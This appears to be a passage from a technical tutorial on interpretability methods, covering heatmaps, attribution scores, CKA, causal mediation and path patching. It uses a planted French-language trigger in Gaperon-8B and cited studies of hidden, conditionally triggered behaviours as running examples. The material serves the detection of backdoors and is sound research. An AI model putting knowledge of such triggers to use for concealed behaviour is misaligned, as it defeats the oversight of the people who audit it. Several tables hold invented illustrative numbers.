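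| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| English passage, fake trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English passage, real trigger | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| French passage, fake trigger | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| French passage, real trigger | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bad pair compares the top and bottom rows, where all three neurons rise from 1 to 5. To repair it, the researcher keeps the passage in English and changes only the trigger. Neuron A now rises by 4, neuron C by 2 and neuron B not at all. A second pair keeps the fake trigger and changes the language of the passage. Together, the two pairs show that neuron B responds to language alone and neuron C responds to both language and the trigger.

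Lasnier and colleagues separated the two factors this way, although their language pairs contained no trigger. They ranked attention heads by their effect in each kind of pair and compared the top ten. Three to six heads were in both lists, depending on the model and language. The bad pair would have produced a single list, which could not show whether the trigger uses the same heads as ordinary French text.

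### Controls for a set of pairs

A component's measured effect can vary widely from one clean pair to the next. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of individual connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. In three models, they also reran automated searches for the important connections on randomly resampled sets of pairs. On average, two searches had 56% of their combined connections in common, compared with about 80% when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. These searches used fast approximations that add errors, so the models' behaviour may be more stable than these overlaps indicate. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a result stable only if the average overlap is above 80%.

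Paraphrases help show whether a component responds to the condition or to particular wording. Mueller and colleagues use six phrasings for each arithmetic problem. The answers should also vary. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) warns that a test with a single output word for each type of sentence may identify a mechanism specific to that word.

A near-miss trigger resembles the real one but should not produce the behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues' fake Latin triggers are near misses for an exact phrase. When the condition is a topic, researchers can include near misses in the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes models trained on roughly equal numbers of triggered prompts and prompts on neighbouring subjects paired with ordinary answers. Without such examples, a model might learn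 a broader condition than the researcher intended.

Testing a component on an unrelated behaviour can show that it does something more general. The fine-grained syntax study includes sentences in which the model must match a capital city to its country, with the two words about as far apart as the related words in the syntax examples. If a component has a similar effect on both kinds of sentence, it may only carry information across that distance.

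Among the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward layer, a few will probably seem to follow the condition by chance on any small set of pairs. The researcher should therefore choose neurons on one set and test them on a held-out set. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for this purpose. For the task of identifying who receives an object, it contains names and objects that are absent from the public training and test data.

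A model can use the same mechanism for two sets of inputs even when tests on them identify different components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only how common the tokens were in a copying task and found different sets of connections, but connections that appeared specific to one frequency range also worked in the others. The researchers recommend testing each result on every type of input before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

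### What a pair cannot reveal

Scoring a counterfactual pair by its effect on the output can miss the earlier steps that produce an important signal. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) re-examined how a small model continues numbered lists. Previous work had traced this behaviour partly to one internal feature but had not found what activated it. By measuring the feature's activation instead of the logit difference, Mueller found earlier features that detected numbers and then increasing sequences.

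Pairs also can't show the effect of conditions that nobody thought to vary. If every passage in a set is formal English prose, the results may not hold for dialogue or computer code. Conditions that work only in combination are especially easy to miss. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a planted behaviour that depends on such a combination. Suppose a model switched to French only when a prompt contained a Latin phrase and concerned law. A researcher who added the phrase only to recipes would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the phrase had no effect.

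## Heatmaps of activation change

Once researchers have a set of counterfactual pairs, they often start by mapping where the model's activations differ between the two inputs in each pair. An activation-change heatmap shows these differences in a grid, by layer and by token position or neuron, with stronger colours for larger differences. Making one takes only two runs of the model per pair. Patching every feed-forward neuron separately would take 350,208 further runs per pair, even in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters and 36 layers.

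### From two runs to a grid

For Gaperon-8B's French trigger, a researcher could make a heatmap in five steps:

1. Run the model on an English passage that ends in the real trigger, and on the same passage with a fake trigger of equal length. Record the same activations both times.
2. Subtract the fake-trigger activations from the real-trigger ones.
3. Repeat this for every pair and average the differences.
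4. Divide each average by some measure of normal size, so that layers are comparable.
5. Plot the results with one row per layer.

If the columns are token positions, each cell shows the size of the change in a whole vector, such as the feed-forward layer's output, measured as the length of the difference vector. If the columns are neurons, the researcher fixes one token position, usually the last, and each cell shows the signed change in one neuron's activation. Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons in each feed-forward layer, so a readable plot can show only some of them.

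A position heatmap is blank by construction before the first trigger token, because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions. The blank columns confirm that the passages match up to that token, but they contain no information about the model.

A signed average can also hide changes in activation. If a neuron's activation rises by 3 on half the pairs and falls by 3 on the other half, its signed average change is 0. Its average absolute change is 3, the same as for a neuron whose activation rises by 3 on every pair. Plotting both averages distinguishes the two cases.

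### Normalisation and the growing residual stream

The residual stream vector tends to get longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this happens whenever the layers' additions point partly in the same direction as the stream. Differences between inputs also grow. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) measured the average difference between two contrasting sets of prompts in Qwen3-4B and found that its length rose from 0.33 at the first layer to 221 at the last. A heatmap of these differences with a single colour scale for all layers would make the early layers look empty.

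A large difference in a long vector may matter less than a small one in a short vector, because each layer rescales the stream before reading it. Researchers can therefore plot the relative change

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{\lVert h^{(\ell)}_{1}-h^{(\ell)}_{0}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(\ell)}_{0}\rVert}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the residual streams with and without the trigger. If the stream has length 10 at layer 5 and changes by 1, the relative change is 10%. If it has length 200 at layer 30 and changes by 10, the relative change is 5%. The raw heatmap makes layer 30 look ten times as important as layer 5, and the normalised one makes it look half as important.

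Normalisation doesn't remove the tendency for late layers to look brightest. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with two different questions and measured a normalised squared difference at the last token. The difference rose almost steadily, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. Almost any change of instruction would probably produce a heatmap that brightens towards the output, so this pattern is poor evidence that a particular late layer controls the behaviour.

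Other ways of normalising create their own artefacts. Dividing each row by its largest value gives every layer a bright cell, even if the layer's changes are only noise. Dividing a neuron's change by its standard deviation on ordinary text magnifies neurons that hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 0.005, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is eight standard deviations, but the neuron still adds almost nothing to the stream.

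Dividing a layer's output by the size of the stream can also mislead. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this ratio in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and found that it dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again in the last few layers. A heatmap on this scale could therefore be dim in the second half and bright at the end for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

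### Differences inherited from earlier layers

A difference that one layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If layer 12 of Gaperon-8B first wrote the information that the trigger was present, a heatmap of the stream would show a difference in all twenty rows after layer 12's, even if the later layers did the same thing on both inputs.

Plotting each feed-forward layer's output instead of the residual stream removes this simple carry-over. But later layers still receive different inputs, so their outputs will usually differ too. Csordás and colleagues measured this dependence by skipping one layer and recording how much later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B affected later layers much more than skipping one in the second half, although the late layers mattered about as much for the model's predictions.

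An early difference can therefore brighten many later rows. The heatmap does not show which layers start the change and which react to it. Finding out requires an intervention such as activation freezing.

### Three neurons and a signed score

Even at one layer and position, the neuron whose activation changes most does not necessarily affect the logit difference most. The table gives invented activations for three neurons in Gaperon-8B's final layer. Alignment is the constant that converts a neuron's activation into its direct contribution to the logit difference.

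| Neuron | Fake trigger | Real trigger | Change | Alignment with French | Change × alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | +8 | 0.01 | +0.08 |
| Q | 1 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 0.6 | +0.90 |
| R | 0.5 | 3.5 | +3 | −0.2 | −0.60 |

On a heatmap, P is the brightest of the three and Q the dimmest. But P's output has almost no effect on the choice of language, while Q's small rise adds 0.9 to the logit difference. R also responds to the trigger, but it makes English more likely.

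The last column is the score that Liu and colleagues use in perturbation probing, their method for finding the feed-forward neurons behind a behaviour:

$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n, \qquad c_n = d\cdot w_{\text{out},n}$$

Here $\Delta a_n$ is the change in neuron $n$'s activation between the two inputs, $w_{\text{out},n}$ is its write direction, and $d$ is the direction in the residual stream that makes one behaviour's tokens more likely relative to the other's. The alignment $c_n$ depends only on the weights, so computing the score requires no model runs beyond those used for the heatmap.

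The sign matters when researchers intervene on several neurons together. Setting Q to zero in the triggered run lowers the logit difference by 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5. Setting all three to zero lowers it by only 0.89, because removing R raises it. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their change alone, ablating 50 neurons had less effect than ablating 10. Their own method still ranks neurons by the absolute value of the score, so R would come second in this example. A researcher who wants only the neurons that favour French has to check the sign separately.

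The score works poorly for models such as Gemma that normalise a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. For these models, Liu and colleagues replace $c_n$ with a value they measure by slightly raising and lowering the activation and recording the change in the logit difference.

### Ablation, patching and restoration

Liu and colleagues treat a high score as a hypothesis and follow it with three tests on the top-ranked neurons, usually 50 of them.

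The researchers test whether the neurons are necessary by ablating them, here by setting their write directions to zero. They test sufficiency by patching the neurons' activations from an input that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't. For restoration, they alter an input to weaken the behaviour, then return the neurons to their values on the original input. If the logit difference recovers completely, they conclude that the neurons account for the whole effect of the alteration.

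Patching and restoration both put the triggered state into an untriggered run, so they fill the same cell in the two-by-two test. Restoration is better controlled because it uses a matched pair. None of the three tests puts the untriggered state into a triggered run. Ablation comes close, but it sets a neuron to zero rather than to its untriggered value. For neuron Q, ablation removes 1.5 from the logit difference, while returning it to its untriggered activation of 1 would remove only 0.9.

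The tests can also disagree, for example when either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the effect of patching depends on how much a carrier's signal differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on how large the signal is on the current input, and neither quantity limits the other.

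### The feed-forward-to-skip ratio

Liu and colleagues also propose a quick way to predict whether ablation will work. They compare what the last feed-forward layer adds along the behaviour direction with what is already in the residual stream on entry to that layer:

$$\text{FFN/Skip} = \frac{\lvert d\cdot \mathrm{FFN}^{(L-1)}\rvert}{\lvert d\cdot h^{(L-1)}\rvert}$$

The superscript $L-1$ marks the last layer, with layers numbered from 0. If the incoming stream contributes 5 to the logit difference and the feed-forward layer adds 2, the ratio is 0.4. The ratio is also 0.4 if the layer subtracts 2, because the formula discards signs. Liu and colleagues report that ablation tends to work when the ratio is above 0.3, and that below 0.2 the signal has mostly arrived by other routes, such as attention. They say they observed these thresholds and did not derive them or predict them in advance.

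The ratio is hard to rely on because the paper reports it inconsistently. For language choice in Qwen3-4B, it gives 0.20 when discussing why ablation failed, but 0.57 when discussing why a different intervention succeeded. It also reports both 1.06 and 6.10 for Qwen2.5-7B. The formula uses only the feed-forward output, but the discussion describes a quantity that also includes attention. The paper reports that a version without attention predicted the effect of ablation less well (an $R^2$ of 0.52 instead of 0.81).

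### Eight behaviours on Qwen3-4B

The main result for locating a behaviour switch comes from applying the same procedure to eight behaviours in one model. Liu and colleagues found high-scoring neurons for all eight, but ablating them mattered for only two. Three of the behaviours show the contrast:

| Behaviour | What differs between the inputs | Layers with the top 50 neurons | Change in logit difference after ablation | Ratio |
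|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's premise is wrong or correct | 20–35 | −80% | 0.57 |
| Language choice | English or Chinese prompt | 32–35 | 0% | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic | Digits in the problem | 31–35 | 0% | Not given |

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The logit difference here is the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes", so ablation made the model more likely to accept a false statement. The paper gives the 80% figure for 50 neurons in one place and for 200 in another, so the size of the group is uncertain. Changing the premise alters both the facts and the social pressure to agree, but three kinds of pair led to largely the same neurons, with 30 to 35 of the 50 in common.

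The other behaviour that depended on the identified neurons was refusing harmful requests, where ablation mostly altered the wording of the refusals.

For language choice, ablating up to 200 neurons produced no Chinese on English prompts. The paper describes these neurons as responders, which react strongly to the change of input but whose write directions have little to do with the output choice, much like neuron P. They still reached the top 50 because a ranking fills those places whether or not the scores are large enough to matter. The prompt pairs may also have contributed, because an English prompt and a Chinese one differ in nearly every token.

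Liu and colleagues did change the language with a different intervention. When they added the Chinese direction to the residual stream at layer 20, the model answered in Chinese on 99.1% of 580 English prompts. This worked best in the middle layers and had no effect from layer 24 onwards, well before the layers with the high-scoring neurons. Those neurons may therefore read out a language that earlier layers had already set. However, the researchers added a vector of the same size at every layer, and residual-stream vectors are much larger in late layers. The intervention was therefore relatively weaker there, which may partly explain why it failed.

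The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. Amplifying the identified neurons changed nothing here either, but the input pair may not have varied the condition that the researchers meant to study. The paper labels the behaviour "math detection", yet both inputs were maths problems, with different digits.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ablation works when later training counteracts a tendency from pretraining and does so through feed-forward neurons. Two positive cases out of eight are weak support for this rule. The warning about activation change is better supported and also holds in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. In that model, 26 neurons ranked highly for more than one of three behaviours, but ablating all 26 affected none of the behaviours.

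### Multiplying the change by a gradient

A neuron in an early layer may have no direct effect on French tokens and still influence the language through later layers. Its alignment $c_n$ is then near zero, and perturbation probing would miss it. Replacing $c_n$ with the gradient of the logit difference $M$ with respect to the neuron's activation includes these indirect routes:

$$\hat\Delta_n = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_n}\,\Delta a_n$$

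The gradient measures how much $M$ would change per unit of a very small change in the activation. One backward pass computes it for every neuron. The score, known as attribution patching, estimates the effect on $M$ of patching each neuron separately.

The estimate assumes the effect is proportional to the activation change. If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation changes by 4, the estimate is 2. But if the response flattens out, following $0.5\,\Delta a - 0.0625\,(\Delta a)^2$, the true effect is only 1.

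Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to non-linear responses in the rest of the network rather than to the patched component's own activation function. They propose a warning score that divides the estimated size of the curved part by the size of the straight-line estimate, which in the example is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can score every component with little compute and correct only those with high scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

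Comparisons with real patching show why such checks are needed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between the estimated and measured effects of connections between components ($R^2$ = 0.27). *AtP* (2024) describes components that the gradient misses because an attention head already gives almost all its weight to one token, so a tiny change has little effect even though a large one might redirect the head. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studied models that control robots, found no significant correlation between the estimated and measured effects in one model (r = 0.089). It concludes that the estimate's reliability depends on the model and that researchers should not assume it carries over to other architectures.

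Liu and colleagues compared their score with three gradient methods on one behaviour in six models. Their score did better on Qwen3-4B, while gradient methods did better on both Llama models. The comparison did not include the plain product of gradient and activation change, so it doesn't show whether $c_n$ or the gradient is the better multiplier.

Because the estimates can be wrong, some researchers use them only to make a shortlist. One experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) ranked neurons by their estimated effect and then intervened on each of the top 300. The final group of 12 combined the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so that neurons with little effect on their own could still be included.

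### Layer-similarity maps

Some heatmaps compare the overall arrangement of activations in a layer instead of individual differences. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold one layer's activations on two runs, with a row for each token position, after subtracting each column's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

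where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the positions have the same arrangement relative to one another, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to map the effect of system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They ran 17 models on 100 questions with 20 system prompts, and counted a layer as changed if the CKA between its activations with and without the system prompt fell below 0.95. Prompts that assigned a character, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed about half the layers on average, while minimal instructions changed about 5%.

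A layer that looks unchanged on such a map can still contain information about the condition. In the 14 smaller models, a classifier identified the type of system prompt from the activations with at least 85% accuracy at every layer, including those where CKA hardly moved. CKA can miss a difference partly because it subtracts the averages, which removes any shift that is the same at every position. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a shift that was constant across different texts and images explained more of the effect of a new question than any of the more complex transformations they tested. Applying this shift alone also moved the models' answers towards the new question.

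A heatmap based on cosine similarity could also highlight different layers from one based on CKA. In Usama and Chang's data, CKA had a correlation of only 0.03 with cosine similarity, compared with 0.99 with another measure of geometric arrangement.

Usama and Chang state that CKA does not by itself establish that the changed layers cause the change in behaviour. To test this, they replaced the activations of the five most changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, and did the same for the five least changed layers. Replacing the most changed layers' activations altered the output more in 16 of the 17 models. They conclude that CKA can locate layers that matter for behaviour. But swapping activations that are nearly the same in both runs is hardly an intervention, so the test is biased towards the most changed layers.

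Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, compared a small Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. Measured by linear CKA, the two models' activations differed mainly in the last three layers, and most in the third from last. Because linear CKA "provides localization but not causal evidence", they then patched that layer's hidden state from the original model into the fine-tuned one. The share of answers recommending urgent care rose by 11.8 percentage points, while the same patch at the third layer produced no significant recovery. This is evidence that the late hidden state affects the advice, but patching the whole residual stream doesn't show that the third-from-last layer produced the change.

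### Which claim a heatmap can support

A heatmap shows only that a layer's activity differs with the condition, which is the weakest claim researchers make about a layer. A neuron whose activity differs in this way is a detector of the condition, at least for the input pairs in the set. Multiplying the change in activation by the alignment or the gradient predicts the neuron's effect, but only an intervention can confirm the prediction.

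If a neuron has exactly the same activation on both inputs, its cell is blank, and copying the activation from one run to the other changes nothing. The neuron therefore cannot carry the difference between the inputs at that position, but it may still be necessary for the behaviour. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 on both inputs and an alignment of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the French score each time, so ablating it could stop the French response. A researcher also cannot rule out a neuron because its cell is dim, since neuron Q changed least of the three and had the largest effect on the French score.

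## Freezing activations: direct and total effects

A heatmap might show that twenty feed-forward layers of Gaperon-8B respond to the Latin trigger. Researchers usually test which of them affect the choice of language by activation patching, which changes a layer's activation while keeping the input the same. What this measures depends on whether later layers can respond to the change or are frozen at recorded values.

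### Three runs and a recovery score

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, describes patching as an experiment with two prompts and three runs. For the twentieth feed-forward layer of Gaperon-8B, the steps would be:

1. Run the model on an English passage that ends in the real trigger. Save the layer's output at the last position and record the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}_1$.
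2. Run the model on the same passage with a fake trigger and record the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}_0$.
3. Run the fake-trigger passage again, but replace the layer's output at the last position with the saved one. Let every later layer recompute, and record $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patch}}$.

Recovery is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patch}}-\mathrm{LD}_0}{\mathrm{LD}_1-\mathrm{LD}_0}$$

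In Gaperon-8B, the median logit difference is −0.7 without the trigger and 6.2 higher with it. A patch that raises the difference from −0.7 to +2.4 covers 3.1 of that 6.2, a recovery of 50%. Recovery is negative if the patch makes French less likely, and exceeds 100% if the patch favours French more than the trigger does. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same two differences to study models that answer questions about images.

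The score is unstable when the gap is small. If the trigger raises the logit difference by 0.1 on one passage, a patch that adds 0.5 has a recovery of 500%, and a few such passages can dominate an average. Averaging the logit differences over all passages before dividing avoids this.

### Restoring and removing the triggered state

The third run puts the triggered state into an untriggered run to test whether that state is sufficient for French. Researchers call this denoising because they treat the triggered run as clean and the untriggered run as corrupted. Noising puts the untriggered state into a triggered run to test whether the triggered state is necessary. Its score is the share of the gap that the patch removes, $(\mathrm{LD}_1-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patch}})/(\mathrm{LD}_1-\mathrm{LD}_0)$. The two patched runs and the two ordinary runs fill the two-by-two table that defines a switch.

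The two directions also reveal different parts of a mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising succeeds when the patch restores a cross-section of the circuit, such as the single neuron in their "Nobel Peace" example. Noising can reveal each necessary component in the circuit, though it misses any that has a backup. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance.

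### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose patching layer 20 recovers 50%. The layer might write French words directly into the residual stream, or it might send a signal that makes later layers write them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these possibilities by controlling which parts of the network can respond.

| Effect of a component | What receives the changed output | What stays frozen |
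|---|---|---|
| Total | Everything after the component | Nothing |
| Direct | Only the final residual stream | All later attention and feed-forward layers |
| Indirect | Only the later layers | The component's own contribution to the final stream |

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a shortcut to measure the direct effect of a feed-forward layer. It subtracts the layer's output from the residual stream just before the final normalisation and adds the layer's output from the other run. All later layers have already been computed by then, so the swap cannot change their outputs. Subtracting this direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

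McGrath and colleagues also fix the scale of the final normalisation, which makes the direct effect linear. It equals $d\cdot(m_1-m_0)$, where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the layer's outputs without and with the trigger, and $d$ is the direction that favours French over English. For a single neuron, the direct effect is its change in activation times its alignment with French.

The final feed-forward layer has no later layers to influence, so its total effect equals its direct effect. Kulumba and colleagues measured a large effect there in Gaperon-8B, but we would expect this from a readout, so it cannot by itself show that the layer chooses the language.

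Direct and total effects can differ greatly in earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues compared them in a seven-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, because later layers partly compensated for the ablation. They had expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, because ablating a layer also disrupts the layers that depend on it.

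### From drug trials to gender bias

These terms come from causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Pearl distinguishes four effects:

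- The total effect compares patients with and without the drug, and lets them take aspirin as they normally would.
- The controlled direct effect compares them while everyone takes the same fixed dose of aspirin.
- The natural direct effect gives patients the drug but keeps their aspirin at the dose they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect withholds the drug but gives patients the aspirin they would have taken with it.

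Pearl then considers a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, even though treatment cures the patient, because the whole effect comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. The controlled direct effect is zero without aspirin and positive with it. Similarly, freezing later layers at their triggered values can give a different result from freezing them at their untriggered values.

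Natural effects are hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Language models don't have this problem, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2.

In Vig and colleagues' main experiment, the treatment was changing one word of the prompt, from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". The outcome was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which rose from 0.14 to 13.1 in the paper's example. They define the total effect as the proportional increase in this ratio, here $13.1/0.14-1$, or about 93. Across 2,873 examples, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3.

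The mediators were coordinates of a word's representation after each layer. The researchers call them neurons, although they are not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. They ran the model on "nurse" and set some of these coordinates to their values for "man". They call the result an indirect effect because they start from the input and measure how much of the word's influence passes through the mediator. McGrath and colleagues would call the same measurement the component's total effect, because they start from the component.

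Changing 4% of the coordinates had as much effect as changing all of them. Of that 4%, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This is weak evidence of where the model computes gender, because the two prompts differ in the word itself, and replacing enough of the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word.

Vig and colleagues found that the individual effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, while changing all coordinates together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that the neurons act synergistically. But their metric would produce a gap like this even without synergy, because it uses the ratio of two probabilities, which is the exponential of the logit difference. Suppose that each of ten neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.6. Their separate effects of 0.6 add up to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of 109. There is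 no synergy in this example, since each neuron adds 0.47 to the logit difference and all ten add 4.7.

For attention heads, by contrast, the sum of the separate effects on sentences where "she" changed to "he" was within about 11% of the joint effect in every model. The total effect on those sentences was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and the ratio is almost linear for such small changes.

Direct and indirect effects for these heads also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues in such a non-linear model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later explained this by proving that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is small when both change little between the two prompts, or when the later layers respond almost linearly. Swapping one pronoun changes little, but when they reran a gender-bias task from the 2020 paper, noising and denoising still ranked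 the heads only moderately alike (correlation 0.60).

### Patching one route

An indirect effect may pass through many later components. Path patching measures one route at a time by changing what a chosen component receives and holding the other routes at recorded values. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method. To test the route from component A to a later component B, and from there to the output, a researcher needs four runs:

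1. Run the untriggered input and save all activations.
2. Run the triggered input and save A's output.
3. Run the untriggered input with A's triggered output, but freeze everything between A and B at its untriggered value. Save what B now computes.
4. Run the untriggered input again with only B's output replaced by this saved value. Let the components after B respond.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised this to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. The input can reach the output by four routes, and the researchers give each route its own copy of the input:

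$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing only $x_3$ measures the effect that passes through both layers. The table shows how much the output rises when a copy changes from 1 to 2, where $f_0(x)=2x$ and $f_1$ either is linear or squares its input.

| Copy changed | Route | $f_1(z)=3z$ | $f_1(z)=z^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
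| $x_0$ | Skips both layers | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | Through $f_0$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | Through $f_1$ only | 3 | 7 |
| $x_3$ | Through both | 6 | 16 |
| Sum of the four | | 12 | 26 |
| All changed together | | 12 | 30 |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect in the linear network, but in the other network their sum is 4 less than the joint effect. Routes in a transformer can interact in the same way.

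Researchers also differ in what they freeze. *Interpretability in the Wild* and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) freeze attention heads but let feed-forward layers recompute. A "direct" effect of one head on another may then pass through a feed-forward layer between them, which could hide a switch in that layer.

### A toy network with two blocks

In a hypothetical network, the logit difference is −2 without the trigger and +3 with it. Block A detects the trigger and writes a signal that only block B reads. When B receives the signal, it adds 5 to the logit difference. The table shows what happens on an untriggered input.

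| Patch | B's contribution | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 0% |
| A in its triggered state, B free to respond | 5 | +3 | 100% |
| B in its triggered state | 5 | +3 | 100% |
| A in its triggered state, B frozen | 0 | −2 | 0% |

A's total effect is 100% and its direct effect is 0%. B has no later blocks to act through, so both of its effects are 100%. Noising gives the same total effects, because returning either block to its untriggered state on a triggered input lowers the logit difference to −2.

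The total effects add up to 200%, so they cannot be shares of responsibility. A's signal acts only through B, so the two patches measure the same 5 units at different points on one route. In a chain of ten such blocks, the total effects would add up to 1,000%. If two parallel blocks must both be active, the effects of denoising each one alone would add up to 0%.

With the final normalisation held fixed, the logit difference is a sum of contributions to the residual stream, so the direct effects of all components, plus any difference in the token's starting vector, do add up to the whole gap. Here the direct effects are 0% for A and 100% for B. But these figures only show which block writes the answer. A ranking by direct effect would put A last, even though B would never act without A's signal.

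Now suppose that A directly adds 2 to the logit difference and B amplifies this by adding another 3. Patching A still recovers 100%, as in the original network. Path patching separates the two cases, because A's direct route now recovers 40% and its route through B recovers 60%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for distinguishing this kind of amplification from mediation, where the first component acts only through the second.

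In the original network, both A and B pass the two-by-two test for a switch, but B is a readout that only converts A's signal into output scores. The output follows B when the states of A and B conflict, even though B does not make the decision.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching to study the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. A typical prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. The score was the total probability the model gave to later years minus the total it gave to the others, and it averaged 81.7%.

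For the counterfactual input, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the starting year with "01". If the original year was 1732, a component that normally favours years after 1732 should then favour years after 1701, including many that are too early. The researchers patched the direct route from each attention head and feed-forward layer to the output. The last four feed-forward layers, 8 to 11, mattered most, along with one attention head. These feed-forward layers depended on attention heads to bring the starting year to the last position.

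They then compared direct and indirect effects:

| Feed-forward layer | Drop from patching direct route | Drop from patching indirect routes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can only affect the answer directly. Layer 8 mostly influences the other feed-forward layers, much like A in the toy network, while layer 10 mostly affects the answer directly. These percentages are not shares of a whole either, since they add up to 185% even without layer 11. That is more than the score lost when the researchers patched the whole circuit at once, which lowered the score from 81.7% to −36.6%. When they gave the circuit its normal inputs and patched everything outside it, the score was 72.7%.

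No single layer or neuron acts as a switch here. A neuron can only scale its fixed write direction, but the set of correct years changes with the prompt. Most of layer 10's 3,072 neurons had almost no direct effect on the score, and the ten most important together produced a rough version of greater-than.

GPT-2 also used the circuit when it was given the end year of an event and asked for the start year, and it wrongly favoured later years. Hanna and colleagues had therefore found components that compare years, but not a mechanism that reliably determines when the comparison is appropriate.

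Later work casts some doubt on rankings of attention heads for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the heads in both directions and found a correlation of 0.51 between the two rankings in GPT-2 small but only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. They did not rank the feed-forward layers.

### Context or prior knowledge

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* studies a choice that is closer to a behaviour switch. A prompt states that the capital of France is London, tells the model either to ignore or to follow this context, and asks for the capital. The correct answer is "Paris" if the instruction is to ignore the context and "London" otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such prompts and then patched the outputs of its attention layers at the last position.

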